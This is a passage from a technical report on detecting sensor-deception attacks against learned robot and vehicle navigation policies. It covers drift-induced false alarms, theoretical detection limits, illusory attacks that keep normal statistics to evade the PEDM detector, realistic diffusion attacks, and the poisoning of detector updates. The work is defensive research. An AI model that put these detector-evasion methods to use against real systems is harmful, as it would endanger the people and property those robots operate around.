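$$p(o_t,a_t,o_{t+1})=\underbrace{p(o_t)}_{\text{what the robot meets}}\;\underbrace{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}_{\text{how it responds}}\;\underbrace{p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)}_{\text{what happens next}}$$

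A new building mainly changes what the robot's sensors observe. An autoencoder trained on scans of plaster walls may reconstruct scans of warehouse shelving badly, while a forecast of how fast a wall gets closer may still work. A crowd also changes how the scans vary over time, because people cross the laser beams in ways that the robot's own movement does not explain. Weather can have both effects, since raindrops reflect some laser pulses early and low sun can wash out a camera image.

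Retraining the policy changes how the robot responds, even in the same building with the same sensors. If the new policy keeps the robot further from walls, its scans also change. Detectors that use the policy's internal activations are the most vulnerable to retraining. The highway detectors from Cagliari used 512 of these activations, and a new training run would generally give them different meanings even if the car drove the same way. The engineer would then have to retrain the detector with every policy update.

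Xu and Li add that a model's internal statistics can drift with the hardware model, firmware version and installation site. Panda and Guo criticise recurrent autoencoders and similar sequence models for being too sensitive to shifts that no attacker caused, though they were arguing for a different method.

### How a worn scanner causes both errors

Suppose a new scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 6 centimetres from its predicted value. After two years of use, the scanner reads 3 centimetres short on average. The table shows how often the detector raises an alarm on clean readings and under two attacks.

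| Scanner and alarm limit | Clean readings | Attack adds 8 cm | Attack subtracts 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 6 cm | 0.3% | 84% | 84% |
| Worn, 6 cm | 6.7% | 31% | 99% |
| Worn, 9 cm | 0.1% | 2% | 84% |
| Worn but corrected by 3 cm, 6 cm | 0.3% | 84% | 84% |

At ten readings a second, the worn scanner causes a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds. Raising the limit to 9 centimetres solves that problem, but the detector then misses 98% of readings to which the attacker adds 8 centimetres. Adding distance is the more dangerous of the two attacks because it makes a wall look further away. The wear cancels part of the added distance, so the false reading looks more normal than it would on a new scanner.

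Correcting the 3-centimetre error restores the original performance, but someone has to establish that wear caused it, for instance by measuring a wall at a known distance. A detector that corrected itself from recent readings could adjust to a slow attack as it would to wear, and so fail to detect it.

### Camera blackouts and laser noise in the Cranfield maze

Ordinary sensor failures can produce readings as strange as those from any attack. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) measured how such failures affect learned navigation in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*. Their Cranfield University benchmark tests policies rather than detectors, so it provides no detection or false-alarm rates.

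A simulated robot had 50 steps, about ten seconds, to reach a goal in a maze 10 metres square. In each episode, a square zone with sides of 3, 5 or 7 metres appeared at a random place. While the robot was inside the zone, a camera zone turned the whole image black, and a laser zone altered each of the 20 distance readings with strong random noise, on a scale of up to 5 metres.

The experiments compared TD3, PPO, PPO-LSTM (which adds a memory of earlier steps) and DreamerV3 (which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions). Each policy ran for 100 episodes, five times.

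The laser comparison included only TD3 and PPO, because PPO-LSTM failed to learn the task and DreamerV3 brought no improvement. Both policies trained without noise. With a 7-metre noise zone, which can cover about half the floor, the share of episodes in which TD3 reached the goal fell from 87.2% to 51.4%, and PPO's share fell from 83.0% to 35.2%. Both policies always received the exact distance and direction to the goal, so the drop came only from bad obstacle readings.

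The camera policies had an easier task in one respect, because the goal was always in the centre of the maze. The table shows how often they reached it.

| Algorithm | Trained without blackouts: no zone | Trained without blackouts: 3 m zone | Trained with 3 m zones: no zone | Trained with 3 m zones: 3 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 73.2% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 73.2% |
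| PPO-LSTM | 82.2% | below 68.4% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| PPO | 71.6% | below 68.4% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

Training with blackouts helped three of the four algorithms cope with a blackout of the same size, but all four did at least slightly worse when the camera worked. PPO-LSTM has memory and could in principle have remembered where the goal was, but it did the worst of the four after training with blackouts.

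A detector that examines only the image can't tell whether the camera has failed, someone has covered the lens or the robot has entered a completely dark room, because all three produce the same black pixels. An alarm that means "do not trust this camera" is correct in all three cases, but one that means "someone is attacking" is correct only when someone has covered the lens. A tester has to choose between those meanings before counting false alarms.

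The robot's movements also changed, which matters for detectors that monitor actions. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 runs for each of two PPO policies that used the laser:

| Training | Zone in the test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | 7 m | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 m noise zones | None | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 m noise zones | 7 m | 49 | 51 | 0 |

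The policy trained without noise tended to stop inside the zone. When it did, a detector that flagged the noise would keep its alarm on until the episode ended, because the robot never left. The policy trained with noise kept driving, which nearly doubled its successes and more than doubled its crashes. The total penalty for running out of time was 1 point, the same as for a crash, so the robot had nothing to gain by waiting.

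Retraining changed the camera policies' behaviour as well. In tests on an obstacle-free map with a 3-metre blackout around the goal, a PPO policy trained without blackouts succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and usually stopped when the image went black. One trained with blackouts succeeded in 75 by driving in circles until it found the goal. A detector trained on the old policy's movements might well flag this circling, even though the new policy's training had rewarded it.

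### From a simulator to a vehicle

Simulators let engineers record thousands of clean and attacked drives cheaply, but clean simulated readings often vary less than real ones. If simulated errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a detector that flags errors larger than 3 centimetres raises false alarms on 0.3% of clean readings. If the real scanner's errors have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the same detector raises false alarms on 13%.

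Resetting the limit on the real hardware may not be enough. The Amigobot team did this, but its history sum still missed most of the 0.20-metre attacks it had caught in simulation.

Attacks can also unfold differently on hardware. In 2022, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues, in *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, attacked a tracked military vehicle named Tor through its internal network, first in a simulator and then for real. False messages about the generator had these effects:

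- **In the simulator:** the high-voltage system shut down and stayed off. When the attack ended, the generator restarted but got stuck warming up.
- **On the vehicle:** the generator stopped, restarted after a couple of seconds and stopped again. It repeated this cycle until the team ended the attack to avoid damage.

The simulated attack caused one long outage, while the attack on the vehicle caused a repeating cycle. A detector trained on the simulated attack would therefore have learned to recognise the outage but not the cycle. However, the tests also differed in message rate, as the attackers sent 30 messages a second in the simulator and 10 on the vehicle.

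Kaasen and colleagues also trained a decision tree to classify network packets. It missed less than 1% of malicious packets and raised false alarms on about 5% of benign ones. Their data contained 317,000 malicious packets and only 18,000 benign ones, whereas benign packets outnumber malicious ones in an ordinary drive. They expected more realistic traffic to weaken the result considerably. Because the detector examined packets rather than sensor readings, its error rates provide little evidence of how well a detector would recognise a false laser scan.

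### Learning again after a change

If normal data have shifted, the obvious remedy is to retrain the detector on new recordings. In *Detecting Cyber-Physical Threats Against Autonomous Robotic Systems in Routine Missions*, Bezemskij (2017) built a detector for a physical robotic vehicle with this in mind. It learned from attack-free runs and treated every sensor as a stream of numbers, with no information about what the sensor measured, so an operator could retrain it after a sensor upgrade without redesigning it.

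The attacks included false packets, a rogue device on the robot's internal network, and interference with the compass. Bezemskij describes the results as promising for most attacks, but accepts that a detector designed for one environment or attack might do better. He also limits the method to routine missions, in which large departures from the robot's usual behavior are suspicious. That covers a robot that patrols the same yard every night, but not one that delivers to a new address each time.

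Retraining a detector can remove false alarms, but it can also hide attacks. Bezemskij proposes that a robot could relearn with a defective sensor to finish a routine mission. For example, if the robot's compass is off by up to 20 degrees whenever it passes a steel door, the retrained detector would treat errors of that size as normal. It would stop raising false alarms at the door, but it might also miss a magnet that turns the compass by 15 degrees.

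A useful sign of attack may also have a harmless cause. Bezemskij cites earlier work in which flooding a robot's wireless connection made the robot vibrate slightly, but enough for a purpose-built detector to pick up. Driving over gravel also makes a robot vibrate. His own experiments included a broken wheel alongside the attacks, which is a good comparison because a damaged robot and an attacked one can both drift off course.

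### Real drone flights in Texas

*Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study at East Texas A&M University that tested detectors on 22 whole flights left out of their training. The flights came from a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, of which 42 were normal and 54 took place under controlled satellite spoofing. Some attacks gave a single false location, while others gave one that changed over time.

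The detectors looked for signs of spoofing in the speed, direction and duration of the drone's movements, without using any satellite-position data. This can work because a drone that receives a false position corrects its course, which shows up in its movement. A strong gust also makes a drone correct its course, so the normal flights need to include windy ones.

The researchers compared eight models and found that those already trained on large collections of other time-based data did best. One of them, Chronos, had what appears to be an F1 score of 97.5% on sequences of ten readings. From the definition of F1,

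$$\frac{FP+FN}{TP}=2\left(\frac{1}{0.975}-1\right)\approx0.05$$

so the model made about 5 errors for every 100 abnormal sequences that it caught. Harrison gives no false-alarm rate, and the score alone cannot supply one. If every error was a miss, there were no false alarms at all. If every error was a false alarm, and the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences, the false-alarm rate was about 5%. For a detector that checked one sequence per second, that would be a false alarm every 20 seconds.

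*Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks* (Shin, 2025), an earlier thesis from the same research group, reports false-alarm rates below 1% and classification performance of up to 98.9%, also without satellite-specific data. At one check per second, a 1% rate would still mean 36 false alarms an hour.

Testing on whole flights held out of training shows that the detector can work on a new flight, but not necessarily on a new kind of spoofing. If the training data included both fixed and changing false locations, neither was new in the test. A stricter test would be to train the detector only on fixed false locations and test it on changing ones.

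The test's 22 flights are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If they had the same mix as the whole dataset, about ten were normal. A detector that raised no false alarms on those ten could still raise them on up to about a quarter of normal flights. The study used recorded flights, with checks during flight planned as a next step, and did not involve a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

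### Satellite signals under unfamiliar conditions

A change of conditions can make a learned detector useless. EIN Presswire's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release about research from China's National University of Defense Technology, reports that some learned spoofing detectors are about 50% accurate in unseen scenarios. That is no better than guessing when genuine and false signals are equally common. A scenario might change from a stationary receiver to a moving one, or from a weak spoofing signal to a strong one.

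The Chinese team tried to reduce this loss by including a physical law in the training. A satellite signal contains a repeating code and a carrier wave, and the receiver can use either to measure how its distance from the satellite changes. For a common GPS signal, moving 19 centimetres further away shifts the carrier by one full wave and delays the code by the time light takes to travel that distance. The two measurements should therefore change by almost the same amount, whether the receiver is on a mast or in a car, but counterfeit signals often make them disagree.

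Other detectors receive the mismatch between code and carrier as an extra input, which they may learn to ignore during training. The new method also changes the loss function to penalize predictions that conflict with the law. Its average accuracy was above 98% in familiar scenarios, and it retained more than 92.7% of that accuracy in ten unfamiliar ones. Retaining 92.7% of a 98% accuracy would leave about 91%.

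EIN Presswire reports a lead of 23.5% over an ordinary convolutional network and 46.2% over a traditional detector based on the same physical law. The law alone was evidently not enough, possibly because a fixed limit on the mismatch suits some receivers and signal strengths better than others.

Both the attack and the receiver's movement varied across these scenarios, and the spoofing signals ranged from about 10% stronger than the genuine ones to ten times as strong. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how much of the loss came from harmless changes. The AirSim drone detector is a clearer example because its accuracy dropped on a new course while the attack method stayed the same.

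### What fits on the robot's computer

A larger training set can cover more buildings and kinds of weather, but some detectors then need more memory and computing time. A nearest-neighbour detector, for instance, has to store its examples. At ten scans a second, 100 hours of driving produce 3.6 million scans, which fill about 518 megabytes at 36 distances per scan and 4 bytes per distance. Comparing each new scan with every stored one would take about 1.3 billion multiplications a second.

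Bezemskij tested his detector's running time, processor use and memory on a Raspberry Pi 1, a small computer released in 2012. It has at most 512 megabytes of memory, which is too little for the stored scans alone.

A detector that keeps only the mean and covariance of the same scans needs 1,332 numbers, or about 5 kilobytes. Xu and Li point out that the smaller size depends on stronger assumptions about the data. If a robot spends half its time in narrow corridors and half in a large hall, the average scan resembles neither. The detector then scores real scans from both places as somewhat unusual, and a false scan halfway between them as the most normal.

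A detector may also run too slowly on a robot's computer. The satellite detector takes 0.353 milliseconds per check, far less than the 100 milliseconds between readings at ten readings a second, but the robot's computer may be slower than the one used in the test. Autoencoders usually need more computation, and Xu and Li consider them hard to run on low-power devices. Sending the readings to a nearby computer saves the robot's battery, but it adds delay, exposes the data, and stops the check whenever the connection fails.

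Xu and Li describe a compromise in which a check that needs little computation screens every reading, and a detector that needs more examines the suspicious ones. Suppose a robot has a 20-watt-hour battery and draws 8 watts, so it runs for 2.5 hours. Running a detector that draws another 2 watts all the time would cut this to 2 hours. If the first check sends only 2% of readings to the detector, the robot loses less than a minute. In a crowded station it might send 40%, and the loss grows to about 14 minutes. The detector also competes with the navigation policy for processor time when the policy has the most people to avoid.

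## What happens when attackers change their methods?

Unlike wear and weather, which also change a robot's readings, an attacker can study the detector and choose a method it misses. The defender can then update the detector, and the attacker can change methods again. The defender cannot detect every attack, because some altered sequences of readings contain no evidence of tampering.

### The most that any detector can achieve

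Suppose clean drives produce a sequence of readings $x$ with probability $P(x)$, and attacked drives produce it with probability $Q(x)$. Any detector that examines the sequence amounts to a set $A$ of sequences that raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate $F$ is the total probability of $A$ on clean drives, and its detection rate $D$ is the total probability of $A$ on attacked drives. The gap between them is

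$$D-F=\sum_{x\in A}\big[Q(x)-P(x)\big]\;\le\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\big[Q(x)-P(x)\big]=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|Q(x)-P(x)\big|$$

The inequality holds because the sum is largest when $A$ contains exactly the sequences that are more likely under attack. The last step holds because $P$ and $Q$ each add up to 1, so the total amount by which $Q$ exceeds $P$ on some sequences equals the total amount by which it falls short on others. Each total is therefore half of the sum of the absolute differences.

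The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and attacked sequences. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no sequence can come from both. If the distance is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the detection rate is at most 11%. If an attacker alters 10 of every 1,000 drives, the detector catches about one of them at best and raises about ten false alarms.

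If the distance is 0, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so an alarm is no evidence of an attack. A larger network or more training data would not help, because the bound holds for every set $A$. It also holds for detectors that monitor the policy's actions, its hidden activations or the curvature around a reading, since these all depend on the same readings.

Even the best detector often falls well below the upper bound. Suppose a laser beam's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and an attacker adds half a centimetre to every reading. The table shows the best possible result at a 1% false-alarm rate.

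| Readings examined together | Total variation distance | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.9% |
| 25 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 57% |
| 400 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

For a single reading, the bound allows 11%, but the best detector reaches only 1.9%. Longer sequences help because the same small shift keeps recurring. At ten readings a second, 400 readings take 40 seconds. Real errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so the evidence would build up more slowly. To stay hidden, an attacker therefore has to make the whole sequence look normal, as well as each reading.

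### Attacks that preserve normal statistics

A half-centimetre shift would do little harm, but an attack can be dangerous without being visible. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A machine starts in one of two situations, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and has to choose the action that suits the situation. Without an attack, its expected return is 1.

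| | Attacker always reports the wrong situation | Attacker keeps the reports at their normal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports naming the rarer situation | 2/3 | 1/3, as normal |
| Total variation distance for one report | 1/3 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1/6 |

The first attacker does the most damage, but after 100 starts the machine would have received about 67 reports of the rarer situation instead of 33, which could reveal the attack. The second attacker still misleads the machine two thirds of the time, but no test on the reports can detect it. The damage it does while staying hidden is only a sixth below the maximum.

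A longer task is harder to falsify because each false reading must also follow plausibly from the last one and from the machine's own action. Franzmeyer and colleagues define an illusory attack as one that minimises the return while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and attacked sequences below a limit $\kappa$. They call the attack perfect when the divergence is zero. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects this limit to the bound above:

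$$\text{total variation distance}\le\sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

A limit of 0.02 therefore keeps the distance at or below 0.1, which is the case where detection cannot exceed 11%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated control tasks. The detector was PEDM, the ensemble of forecasting networks described earlier, with a cumulative sum tuned so that about 3% of clean episodes raised an alarm. The table shows two of the tasks, with a perturbation budget of 0.2 for both the ordinary and the illusory attack.

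| Attack | Cart Pole: episodes flagged | Cart Pole: reward | Pendulum: episodes flagged | Pendulum: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 500 | 3.2% | −189 |
| Ordinary learned attack | 100% | 9 | 100% | −1,387 |
| Illusory attack | 3.7% | 11 | 3.6% | −980 |
| Perfect illusory attack (budget of 1) | 3.1% | 30 | 3.0% | −1,205 |

In Cart Pole, the illusory attack did almost as much harm as the ordinary one, and the detector flagged it about as often as it flagged clean episodes. In Pendulum, the illusory attack did about two thirds as much harm as the ordinary one.

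PEDM missed the attack, as the 3.7% shows, but a different detector might have caught it, because the attackers had adjusted the attack to PEDM's sensitivity. Only the perfect version evades every detector that uses the same readings. Both versions required detailed knowledge of how the simulated machine moves, which an attacker would seldom have for a robot in a busy building.

Ten people unfamiliar with such attacks also watched videos of the two tasks. They identified the ordinary attacks with high accuracy but called the illusory ones suspicious about as often as clean episodes. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

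The experiments also assumed that the robot receives no reward signal while it operates. A robot that hits a wall usually has other evidence that something is wrong, such as a bumper switch or a stalled wheel. The bound does not cover this evidence, which lies outside the falsified readings, but the evidence comes after the collision.

### Routes that make an attack detectable

An independent measurement can reveal an attack before a collision, though this may depend on where the robot drives. In *Secure Navigation of Robots in Adversarial Environments*, Bianchin, Liu and Pasqualetti (2020) analysed a robot that finds its position from satellite signals and the strength of signals from nearby radio stations. The attacker can falsify sensor readings and movement commands at the same time. Bianchin, Liu and Pasqualetti proved that some attacks escape detection, but also showed that a planner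 can choose the robot's commands and waypoints so that an attack either becomes detectable or cannot disrupt the navigation.

To see why the route matters, suppose an attacker shifts only the satellite position 3 metres east, while a genuine radio signal gives the distance to one station to within about a metre.

| Position of the station | True distance | Distance expected from the false position | Difference |
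|---|---|---|---|
| North of the robot | 10 m | 10.4 m | 0.4 m |
| East of the robot | 10 m | 7 m | 3 m |

The first difference is smaller than the radio signal's ordinary error, while the second is three times as large. A planner that keeps the robot within range of two stations in different directions would expose the shift in either case, but a detector that has to work with the policy's route can't control which stations are in range.

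An independent sensor helps only if the attacker cannot falsify its readings so that they are consistent with the first sensor's. Adding a measurement never reduces the total variation distance in the bound, but it may not increase that distance either if the attacker controls both sensors or if the new one measures nothing that the attack affects.

### Detectors that worked until attackers studied them

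Many detectors fail well before these limits. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten proposed methods for detecting altered images and bypassed all of them. Many of the methods missed altered images even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. The methods relied on properties that researchers had wrongly believed all such images share.

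A good result against fixed attacks shows how well a detector works when nobody is trying to evade it. A fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector and time to develop an attack against it. Even this test measures only the damage that one attacker managed to do, such as the 28% loss of reward from an informed attack on a simulated ant.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, provides a way to judge such claims without building an attack. The argument starts from a classifier that can either label an image or reject it as altered. Suppose it labels a clean image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of that image within a distance ε. Then, at least in theory, someone could turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and still gives the right label for every version within ε/2:

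1. If the original classifier accepts the image it receives, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the classifier accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the clean image is within ε/2 of the altered image and the classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the clean one. Within that distance, the original classifier never accepts an image that it mislabels, so the found image's label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

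A strong claim about detection therefore implies a strong claim about classification, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best classifiers of the time. For 12 of the detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows three examples, including two mentioned earlier as alternatives to visual foresight and the curvature test.

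| Detector and image set | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and others, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 67% | 54% |
| Random-noise test (Roth and others), CIFAR-10 | 66% | 79% |

Tramèr considers it more likely that the 12 detectors' results were too optimistic than that the detectors had achieved an unnoticed breakthrough, because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks had already broken many of the detectors. The random-noise test's claim is plausible by this measure, but it may still be wrong.

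The search in step 2 of the argument could take an impractical amount of computation, so it does not provide a usable classifier. However, it uses the same training data as the detector, which matters because a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. The argument also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of an image patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not satisfy this, so the argument does not apply to patches.

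Tramèr's proof concerns images with correct labels, but a robot's policy chooses actions. The same steps should work for a policy that always takes the same action on the same reading, if the "correct" action is the one it would have taken on the true reading. If a detector reliably protected such a policy against changes of up to ε, there would then be a policy that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without a detector. When someone reports near-perfect detection of large changes, engineers can compare that result with how well policies withstand changes half as large without a detector.

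Some budgets are too large for any such claim to be true. One of the 14 detectors had good reported results on handwritten digits at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With that budget, an attacker can often replace one real digit with another. Similarly, an attacker with a large enough budget could alter a robot's scan of a blocked corridor to match a genuine scan of an empty one. No detector that examines only that scan could flag it without also flagging the genuine scan.

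### Realistic changes to images

Tests with small perturbation budgets leave out attacks that change what a scene contains. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests two such attacks, which use a generative image model to keep the altered scene realistic. One stays close to the real scene but may, for example, leave out a pedestrian. The other presents a false but self-consistent sequence of events.

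One of the tested defences, DMBP, reconstructs the true observation from earlier ones. The table gives average rewards for a PPO policy driving on a simulated highway.

| Attack | No defence | With DMBP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary attack with a limited budget | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| Realistic, close to the true scene | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Realistic, false sequence | 0.8 | 2.5 |

DMBP restored most of the reward under the ordinary attack but very little under the realistic ones. In AirSim, the simulator used in the drone study, a driving policy normally earned a reward of 40.3. With DMBP running, the first realistic attack reduced this to 20.8 and the second to 6.2. These figures are averages of ten runs, and the results behind the 20.8 average varied a lot.

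DMBP repairs readings instead of raising alarms, so Sun and colleagues tested detection separately, in video games. Two threshold detectors measured how much each frame of Freeway differed from the previous one. They caught every attack that changed pixels by up to 15 grey levels out of 255, but missed both realistic attacks. A third detector, designed to recognise computer-generated images, caught over 95% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and Freeway but only 3% to 5% of the attacked ones.

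These detectors were fairly simple. The two threshold detectors also missed some attacks that changed pixels by only one grey level, and Sun and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for them. The results show that a detector's success on noisy images is a poor guide to its success on realistic ones, but they do not show that every detector would fail.

The realistic attacks also have weaknesses. A better detector might notice a pedestrian vanishing between two frames. The false sequence can drift so far from reality that a single true frame would expose it. The attacker also needed access to the true scene, the policy and its defences. Each frame took about 0.2 seconds to produce on a desktop graphics card, which is too slow for a camera that delivers ten frames a second.

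### Ways to update a detector

Once an attacker has found a method that works, the defender can change the detector in several ways.

| Update | What it requires | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the threshold | Recent scores from clean drives | Attacked readings that score the same as clean ones |
| Refresh the normal data | Recent clean drives | Attacks that resemble the new normal readings |
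| Add labelled attacks | Confirmed examples of the new method | Methods that nobody has confirmed |
| Retrain the whole detector | Old and new data, and computing time | Attacks missing from both |

Recalibration takes the least work because it changes a single number, the threshold. It suits the harmless drift described in the previous section, but it doesn't change how readings rank. If a new attack scores lower than most clean readings, a threshold low enough to catch it will also flag most of the clean ones. The engineer then has to change the model that produces the scores. Wu and colleagues note that training on attacked examples typically takes a lot of computing power, so a small robot would probably have to receive the new model from a larger computer.

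Updates also take time. Suppose investigators need two weeks to confirm that an attack caused a crash, and engineers retrain the detector once a week. An attack that starts today could keep working for about three weeks. Meanwhile, the attacked readings are unlabeled, so an automatic update may add them to the normal data.

### Forgetting old attacks

Training a neural network on a new attack can make it worse at recognising an old one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on the examples it receives. If those examples don't include the old attack, the loss doesn't penalise weight changes that make the network miss it.

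A detector with two inputs can show this. The first input measures how jagged a laser scan is compared with normal, and the second measures how inconsistent the scan is with the wheel readings. The detector multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the sum is above 0.5. A normal scan has inputs of 0 and 0. The old attack makes scans jagged, which gives inputs of 1 and 0. The new attack makes scans unusually smooth but inconsistent with the wheel readings, which gives inputs of −1 and 1.

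| Training | Weights | Score for old attack | Score for new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack only | 1 and 0 | 1 (alarm) | −1 (missed) |
| Then new attack only | 0 and 1 | 0 (missed) | 1 (alarm) |
| Both attacks together | 1 and 2 | 1 (alarm) | 1 (alarm) |

The weights start at 1 and 0. Training on the new attack lowers the first weight and raises the second by equal amounts until the new attack scores 1. The old attack then scores 0, the same as a normal scan. Some weights would catch both attacks, but training reaches them only if the data still includes the old examples.

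Keeping old examples is therefore the simplest remedy, and laser scans need little storage. Ten thousand attacked scans of 36 four-byte distances take up about 1.4 megabytes, compared with about 71 megabytes for the same number of 84 × 84 grey images.

To measure forgetting, a tester has to rerun every earlier attack after each update. Here is an invented example, with detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate:

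| Detector trained on | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 15% |
| A, then B | 70% | 94% | 18% |
| A, then B, then C | 55% | 81% | 93% |

The detector's detection rate for attack A has fallen by 40 points, so an attacker could go back to the old method. Testing only the latest attack each time would miss this drop, because those rates were 95%, 94% and 93%. Detection rates for attacks not yet in the training data, which measure how well the detector copes with unknown attacks, have hardly improved.

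### When an attacker's data enters the update

A detector updated on recent drives also learns from any attacks in them. Suppose a detector scores every attacked reading higher than every clean one, and the software resets the threshold each night so that 1% of the day's readings exceed it. If the day has 1,000 readings, the 10 highest exceed the threshold. If 20 of the 1,000 came from an attacker, only 10 of those 20 exceed it, so the detection rate drops from 100% to 50%. If 50 came from an attacker, the rate drops to 20%.

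The false-alarm rate falls to zero at the same time, so an engineer who monitored only false alarms would think the update had improved the detector. The update is flawed because the software treats all recent readings as clean.

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, studied contaminated learning in a different system. Their defender, a policy that kept training while it operated, protected a simulated network of 32 computers by isolating infected machines or moving a critical server. In one experiment, the attacker reversed the sign of some rewards, which only delayed the defender's learning. In another, the attacker made one infected computer appear clean and one clean computer appear infected, which could lead the defender to make poor decisions. Including such attacks in training showed promise as a countermeasure.

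A robot's operators can reduce the risk by holding recent drives back from the update until investigators have had time to check them. With a two-week delay, any attack that investigators identify in that time never enters the normal data. But the detector also takes two weeks longer to adapt when someone rearranges the warehouse. Operators can also keep a fixed set of trusted clean drives and known attacks, and reject any update that makes the detector do worse on them. This would catch the falling detection rate in the example above if the set included that attack.

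### Retraining against attackers that learn

A defender can train an artificial attacker to find new attacks instead of waiting for them. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) does this for a simulated office network of 13 machines. The defender is a policy that monitors the machines, sets up decoys and restores infected computers. The attacker tries to reach and disrupt an important server.

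Two defenders had learned to stop a pair of attackers that followed fixed strategies, and neither attacker ever disrupted the server. Potteiger and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defender and gave some of them new abilities. One was flooding machines with traffic, and the other was a stealthier break-in that the defender's monitoring detected 10% of the time instead of 95%.

One of the defenders had won a competition on this network, but even an attacker limited to the original actions learned to beat it, disrupting the server in 66% of time steps. The defender's perfect record had depended on its opponents' strategies as well as their abilities.

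The other defender, KEEP, did withstand a learned attacker with the original abilities. The table shows how often learned attackers disrupted the server before and after Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against them.

| Attacker's abilities | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original and flooding | 43% | 0% |
| Original and stealthier break-in | 71% | 8% |
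| Original, flooding and stealthier break-in | 63% | 0% |

After retraining, KEEP did slightly worse against the two fixed attackers. Its average penalty against them rose from about 15 or 17 points to between 18 and 25, although they still never disrupted the server. Against the attacker with both new abilities, the penalty fell from 894 points to 40.

KEEP probably retained its ability to stop the fixed attackers because they remained in the training mix. Potteiger and colleagues did not test retraining without them, so the study does not show how much the mix prevented forgetting. They also tested the retrained KEEP against the same learned attackers it had trained with. A new attacker trained against this version might have found another weakness, and they leave further rounds of attacker and defender training to future work.

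The researchers also chose the new abilities and designed a reward that guided the attacker through the stages of an attack. The method can therefore find new strategies only within a known set of abilities. For a robot, it might find a new way to time false laser returns, but it would not find an attack that uses a mirror.

### Evidence from navigating robots

Studies of changing attackers cover only parts of this problem. The Amigobot experiments used a real wheeled robot and attacks designed around the detectors, but the detectors used fixed rules and thresholds. Sun and colleagues measured how much reward driving policies lost in simulation, but they tested detection on video games. Bianchin and colleagues analysed robot navigation mathematically, without a learned policy or detector. The illusory attacks targeted simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole.

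There is even less evidence on updating detectors. Bezemskij designed a detector that operators could retrain on a real robot, but did not test it against an attacker who responded to each update. Potteiger and colleagues studied retraining on a computer network, where a defender takes one action at a time on a short list of machines. None of these studies repeatedly updated a learned detector on a navigating robot while an attacker adapted to it.

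Such an experiment would be expensive on real hardware. Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker for 500 rounds of 25 episodes with 100 steps each, or 1.25 million steps. At ten steps a second, a robot would need about 35 hours of driving for one training run, and a successful attacker would spend much of that time crashing it. A simulator avoids the damage, but the final detector would still need testing on the real robot.

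## What should the robot do after an alarm?

Detecting an attack does not by itself change how the robot moves, even if the detector adapts to new attacks. After a correct alarm, the policy still receives the false reading and acts on it unless something else intervenes in time. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) warn that a vehicle may crash even after its detector has caught the attack, in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. The response to an alarm can also be inadequate, as it probably was for the simulated PPO ant, which lost most of its reward under one attack despite near-perfect detection.

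### Distance travelled before the robot stops

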